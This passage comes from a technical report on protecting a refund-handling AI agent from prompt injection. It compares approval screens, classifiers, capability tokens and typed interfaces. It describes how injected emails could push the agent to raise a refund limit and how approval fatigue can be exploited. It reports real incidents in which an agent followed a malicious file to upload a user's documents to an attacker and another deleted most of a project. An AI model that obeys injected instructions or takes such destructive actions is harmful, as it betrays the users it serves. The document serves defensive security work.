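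Let *q* be the probability that the owner rejects a forged change. If the attacker can try *m* times and the owner judges each request independently, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − *q*ᵐ.

With the testers' rate of 13.6%, one attempt succeeds 86% of the time, and at least one of two attempts succeeds 98% of the time. The attacker may also be able to lower *q*. If every complaint produces a prompt, Ana could send dozens of harmless complaints before the email that asks for a higher limit.

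A better screen can raise *q*. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, compared four approval screens with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
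| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The best screen more than halved unsafe approvals but doubled the time per decision. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than an owner would normally see, so real owners would probably be less alert.

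Owners can spend half a minute on a detailed screen only if they see it rarely, so RTBAS and PRUDENTIA matter for security as well as convenience.

Using a classifier instead of human approval avoids approval fatigue, but it makes a language model part of the trusted base. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so instructions injected through an email cannot reach it directly. By default, it blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

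### The developer's work

Published figures allow only a rough comparison of the three styles, because they measure different things:

| Style | Published size | Published delay | Continuing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard rules for shell commands | 10 to 122 rules, in 800 to 5,600 lines | about 4 ms per request in ZTAC | new commands, options and file paths |
| Tokens | no line count found | 0.92 ms for CapLease's ledger steps | keys, expiry, revocation and records of use |
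| Typed tool interfaces in TACIT | about 1,000 shared lines, plus a few hundred per domain | under a second to check a program | a typed interface for each new tool |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that OpenAI's Codex CLI has 120 default rules for shell commands in about 4,700 lines of code, while VS Code's Copilot has 122 in about 5,600. In 52 of the 290 public reports of misuse it collected, a filter had still wrongly predicted what a command would do. A guard for the refund agent needs far fewer rules because it controls a few named settings instead of every possible command.

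A guard that uses labels also needs someone to supply them. FIDES and RTBAS both assume labels are available. A developer might use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, as Costa and colleagues do, but someone may have forwarded it more widely. The right policy for a tool can also vary with the application and the user's request.

To use tokens, a developer needs a service that issues them, a safe place for keys, and code that checks each request. Anthropic describes such a setup for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine where the agent runs code. The virtual machine receives a weaker token for one session, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Anthropic also had to build a proxy that rejects requests to Anthropic's servers unless they carry that token. Anthropic does not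 say how much work this took.

Odersky and colleagues report that TACIT's shared library requires someone who knows Scala's capture checking, but that the interface for each domain is about as long as the JSON tool descriptions it replaces. They connected AgentDojo to TACIT without changing its user tasks or attacks, and the compiler returned few programs for correction. These results cover new interfaces around existing tools, not the time it would take to rewrite a large Python agent in Rust or Scala, or to add reliable type hints to one.

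### Adding a second privileged field

Suppose the shop wants to cap its total refunds at 1,000 dollars a day. The developer adds a `daily_limit` field and changes `refund` to keep a running total and compare it with the limit. If the developer forgets the comparison, none of the three styles reports an error, and the shop finds out when a day's refunds exceed 1,000 dollars.

The styles differ in how they protect writes to the field. With the runtime guard, `change_setting` already checks the name and value of any setting, so it covers `daily_limit` without changes. The developer only has to add the field to the owner's confirmation page. But the developer might write a separate tool instead:

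```python
def change_daily_limit(value):        # a new tool for the model
    settings.daily_limit = value      # no call to guard.decide
```

This runs normally but leaves the new field unprotected. The mistake goes unnoticed unless a reviewer or a test catches it, or Ana asks the agent to raise the daily limit.

With capability tokens, the developer writes a `DailyLimitSetter` and passes it to the owner's page. If the developer forgets to pass it, the page fails the first time the owner tries to change the daily limit. This is inconvenient but safe, because nobody else can change the field either. The more dangerous mistake is to avoid the extra class by making the old one more general:

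```python
class SettingsSetter:                 # replaces LimitSetter
    def __init__(self, settings):
        self._settings = settings

    def set(self, name, value):
        setattr(self._settings, name, value)
```

Every component that held a `LimitSetter`, including the `import_settings` tool that reads Ana's attachments, can now also change the daily limit, and no error appears. Signed tokens can have the same problem. If the developer left out the caveat "setting = limit" because there was only one setting, every old token also works for the new one.

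With static types in Rust, the developer adds `daily_limit` to both `Proposed` and `Admitted`. The compiler then rejects every line that constructs either type without the new field, and so points out most of the code that needs editing before the program can run. However, it accepts this version of `admit`:

```rust
pub fn admit(change: Proposed) -> Option<Admitted> {
    if owner_confirmed(change.limit) {      // does not check daily_limit
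        Some(Admitted {
            limit: change.limit,
            daily_limit: change.daily_limit,
        })
    } else {
        None
    }
}
```

If the owner confirms a refund limit of 200, an injection can make the agent propose that limit together with a daily limit of 50,000, and the function admits both. The developer can prevent this by having `owner_confirmed` compare the whole proposal, so that the check covers any field added later. The compiler would also accept a new public function in the module that writes an ordinary integer to the daily limit.

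### How friction weakens security

People who find a protection too troublesome may switch it off. Among the 290 reports that Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without approval prompts. One user of the Cursor editor disabled its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. These reports are public complaints, so they can't be used to estimate how common such accidents are. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

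Permissions also tend to become broader than the task requires. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands skip the classifier.

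Even a permission that looks narrow can allow too much. Claude Cowork let its agent contact Anthropic's servers, which the product needs in order to work. The agent then followed instructions in a malicious file and used the attacker's key to upload the user's documents there, which put them in the attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that permission to contact a site is better understood as a capability to use every function the site offers. It responded by adding the proxy that checks for the session token.

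In typed code, a developer with a deadline can take a shortcut by writing `cast(Admitted, value)` to silence a type error. TACIT's ban on casts doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the code that the agent writes.

Some designs require fewer approvals without giving the agent more power. When Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox that let Claude Code work freely inside the project but blocked the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. In the CapLease tests, agents also lost less work when refusals included a reason.

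Zhong, Liao and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had fewer questions to answer. YoloFS also asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

YoloFS could hold a change to the refund agent's `settings.json` until the owner reviewed it. But the agent's programs running inside YoloFS read the changed files in the meantime, so a `refund` function there would already use the new limit of 5,000. The payment service would have to run outside YoloFS and read the version the owner last approved.
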